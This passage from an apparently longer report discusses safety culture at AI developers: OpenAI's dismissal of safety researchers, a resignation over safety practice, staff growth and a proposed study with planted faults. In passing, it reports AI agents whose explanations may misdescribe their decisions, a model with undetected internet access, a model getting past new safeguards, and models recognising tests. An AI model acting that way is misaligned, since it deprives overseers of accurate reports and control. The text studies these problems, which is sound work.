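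Anthropic has some protection from its shareholders. Its board must balance their interests against its public mission, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of its seven directors. But the seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the Trust. Stavros Gadinis, who heads a centre for law and business at Berkeley, credits the agreement between the Trust and the founders with helping Anthropic to hold back its Mythos model for several months in 2026. He adds that they felt they were ahead of competitors at the time. A delay that would let a competitor overtake the company would be harder, and the new structure has not yet been publicly tested by one.

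### When staff speak to outsiders

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. All three had pushed for more openness with outside safety groups or for slower development. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, which the researchers say was a pretext.

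Hindustan Times gives the most detailed account. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones while looking for the source of a press story about the design of its Astra model. The staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

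| Matter | Established | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | OpenAI has published no details | It wanted to punish safety advocacy or work with outsiders | It found several breaches of clear policies |
| Confidential information | A news site published a story about Astra's design | They never shared secrets outside the company | They mishandled sensitive information |
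| Messages on Signal, a private messaging app | Korbak used it to talk to Greenblatt | Disappearing messages are normal security practice | Signal wasn't approved, but wasn't the only reason |
| An executive's email | Wang had access and says she opened a message by mistake | She had asked the company to remove her access | The access itself wasn't a problem |
| Effect on colleagues | Nobody has published a survey | Colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns | It doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns |

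Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Both the researchers and OpenAI have reputations to defend, and OpenAI also has secrets to protect. A company can't let staff decide which secrets to share, and it may have legal reasons for not publishing the evidence. But an employer that wanted to remove critics could also give a vague reason and refuse to elaborate.

Whether the remaining staff speak up depends less on OpenAI's motive for the dismissals than on what they believe it was. Even a justified dismissal can frighten them if they don't know what their colleagues did wrong. In the reporting model used earlier, the expected trouble from speaking (k) rises for anyone who talks to an outside evaluator, because nobody can be sure which conversations are safe. The researchers' letter asks OpenAI for clear rules on such contact. thezvi points out that OpenAI would endorse the letter's recommendations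 whether or not it meant them, so setting clear rules would be better evidence of sincerity than agreeing to them.

Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), says existing law protects California whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a concern inside the company, but not those who disclose information to private groups or the press. He thinks it probably shouldn't protect those disclosures. This gap in protection makes a developer's own rules especially important when it invites evaluators inside, because evaluators learn much of what matters from staff, and frightened staff will answer only the questions they have to.

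In one respect, AI researchers seem much readier to speak out than the workers in earlier studies. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Many have skills that other employers want, and journalists will listen to them, while a worker on an Indonesian building site has neither advantage. But most employees didn't sign, and signing a letter doesn't stop a test that looks unsafe. Whether employees signed also doesn't show how a junior engineer would react to a missing safeguard on the night before a launch.

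People who raise concerns also want an answer. In September 2026, researchers at the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private chats. According to DT Next, their report stalled in OpenAI's official reporting programme until one of them contacted friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid them $500, though it says it acted on such reports immediately. Pransky and colleagues heard a similar complaint from factory workers. A target for answering reports promptly should carry over well to AI developers, because an outsider or employee who reports a problem can say whether the answer solved it.

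### Robinson's resignation

Robinson, who had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, resigned within days of the dismissals, though he gave a different reason. In his essay for The Atlantic, he said OpenAI's culture was broken and that "the time for trial and error is over". He mainly objected to releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He said this approach guarantees periodic failures that grow as models become more capable.

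OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. The GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation supports the claim that it holds models back, but the undetected internet access counts against the claim that it keeps their capabilities within what it can safely manage.

Robinson wants AI developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection. According to CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează*, a Romanian report on the essay, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He saw many launches, so his testimony is useful, but it is one person's judgement rather than a measurement of safety climate.

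His case doesn't fit well with the view that felt responsibility sustains safety, because he plainly felt responsible and still left. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed to fight for change but found it nearly impossible at the company's pace. He also argued that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic until February 2026, described similar pressure in his farewell letter. In the letter, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions, but he didn't say exactly why he was leaving.

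Resignations alone can't show how common such feelings are, because contented employees seldom publish essays and unhappy ones who stay may keep quiet. But if the people who care most about safety tend to leave, a developer's remaining staff could feel less responsible for it overall, even if its policies and targets stay the same.

### Growth, turnover and AI agents

Anthropic grew from seven founders in 2021 to about 5,300 employees in November 2026. It doubled roughly every seven months on average, though the earliest doublings added only a few people. If a company doubles in a year while a fifth of its original staff leave, 60% of its employees at the end of the year are newcomers. At OpenAI, Robinson was among the longest-serving employees after three and a half years.

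A safety practice can survive growth. The trading-stamp scheme kept working while the uranium mine's workforce tripled, but the miners were still receiving stamps. Newcomers at the metal plant learned to wear ear protectors from their colleagues, whom they could see wearing them. It is harder for a new engineer to see that a colleague thought carefully before giving an agent access to the internet.

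*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic who say the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. Anthropic says it remains true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre. Neither the sources' impressions nor the company's statement is enough to establish whether practice has changed. To find out, a developer would need to compare newcomers with longer-serving staff on the same tasks.

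The bigger difference from a factory is that AI developers are passing work to AI agents. According to the NPR story, METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, and researchers attribute most of the acceleration to AI tools that help its staff. An agent can write an explanation of what it did, but nobody can dock its pay or refuse it a promotion. Its explanation may also misdescribe how it reached its decision. Accountability as defined here therefore doesn't apply to agents as it does to employees.

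Developers can change an agent's behaviour through training, which rewards some results and penalises others. This is close to a pure case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem, because training can reward only what the developer measures. Kokotajlo, now a critic of OpenAI, blames "sloppy model training practices" for the behaviour of the company's agents. If he is right, better targets for staff would not have been enough without better targets in training.

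People still have to answer for what AI agents do, but they can watch only a fraction of it. Suppose an engineer runs 50 agents that each take 200 actions a day, and she reads 100 of those 10,000 actions at random. If 20 of the 10,000 break a rule, she has only about an 18% chance of seeing any of the violations. Blaming her for the result would be like judging the supervisor on one month's injuries. It makes more sense to judge her on what she controls, such as which systems the agents could reach, whether monitoring was on, and what she did after an alert.

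Automation can also help safety practice last. A software check that blocks an agent from reaching the internet works on every run, even during a rush, and doesn't depend on what newcomers have learned. Dyreborg and colleagues found that engineering changes prevented more injuries than programmes aimed at behaviour, and developers can often build such changes in code. But people must still maintain the check and notice when it no longer works. OpenAI has already found that its latest model could get past new safeguards.

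### A study developers could run

A developer could avoid much of this uncertainty by introducing process targets to its teams at different times, in random order, and comparing teams that have the targets with teams still waiting for them. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. Managers find it easier to accept than a trial in which half the teams never get the targets, because every team eventually does.

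Suppose 32 teams are split into four groups of eight. No team has targets for the first three months. One group then begins working to targets every three months, the last in month 13, and this part of the study ends after month 15. The targets might require teams to confirm that monitoring works before each test, limit what agents can access, and answer safety concerns within two weeks. A manager would ask about the targets every month and expect reasons, not just a completed form.

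The main measure would be how teams respond to planted faults. Once a month, an outside research group would hide a harmless fault in each team's work, such as a disabled alarm in a sealed copy of a test system or an agent with permissions it doesn't need. Staff would know that faults are planted but not when. The researchers would record whether the team found the fault within a week and whether it told anyone. Over 15 months this would give 480 faults, half of them before the targets began and half after.

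If teams normally find half of the faults, the study would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%, according to a standard calculation that assumes teams differ only modestly from one another. The study would probably miss a much smaller improvement.

Half of the faults should fall within the wording of the targets and half outside it. If teams find more of the faults within the wording and fewer of those outside it, the targets have drawn effort away from unmeasured work, as critics predict. If they find more of both, the targets have probably improved attention more generally. The study would have less power to compare the two kinds, so a joint study with several developers would be better.

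Every three months, the outside group would run an anonymous survey, and keep the responses, asking whether people had noticed a problem without reporting it and what they expected to happen if they reported one. A short test would measure safety knowledge. The researchers would also record whether a launch was near, whether a person or an agent found the fault, and how long the finder had worked there. Managers should never see results for individuals, because that would give staff a new reason to hide what they missed.

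After month 15, the researchers would randomly choose 16 teams to stop the targets and the monthly questions, while the others continued. The researchers would keep planting faults for another year. The critical software controls would stay in place for everyone, and the researchers would restart the targets wherever they found a serious danger. If the teams without targets still found as many faults after a year, including during launches and among newcomers, the practice would have lasted without formal accountability. If their results fell, the developer would know that it needed to keep the targets and monthly questions.

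The teams might talk to one another, which would make them harder to compare, and staff might learn to recognise planted faults, much as a model can recognise a test. The outside group could reduce the second problem by copying faults from real incidents and by checking whether teams also found more genuine ones. The developer should agree before the study starts that the group may publish the results whatever they are, because otherwise outsiders would hear about the study only if the targets worked.
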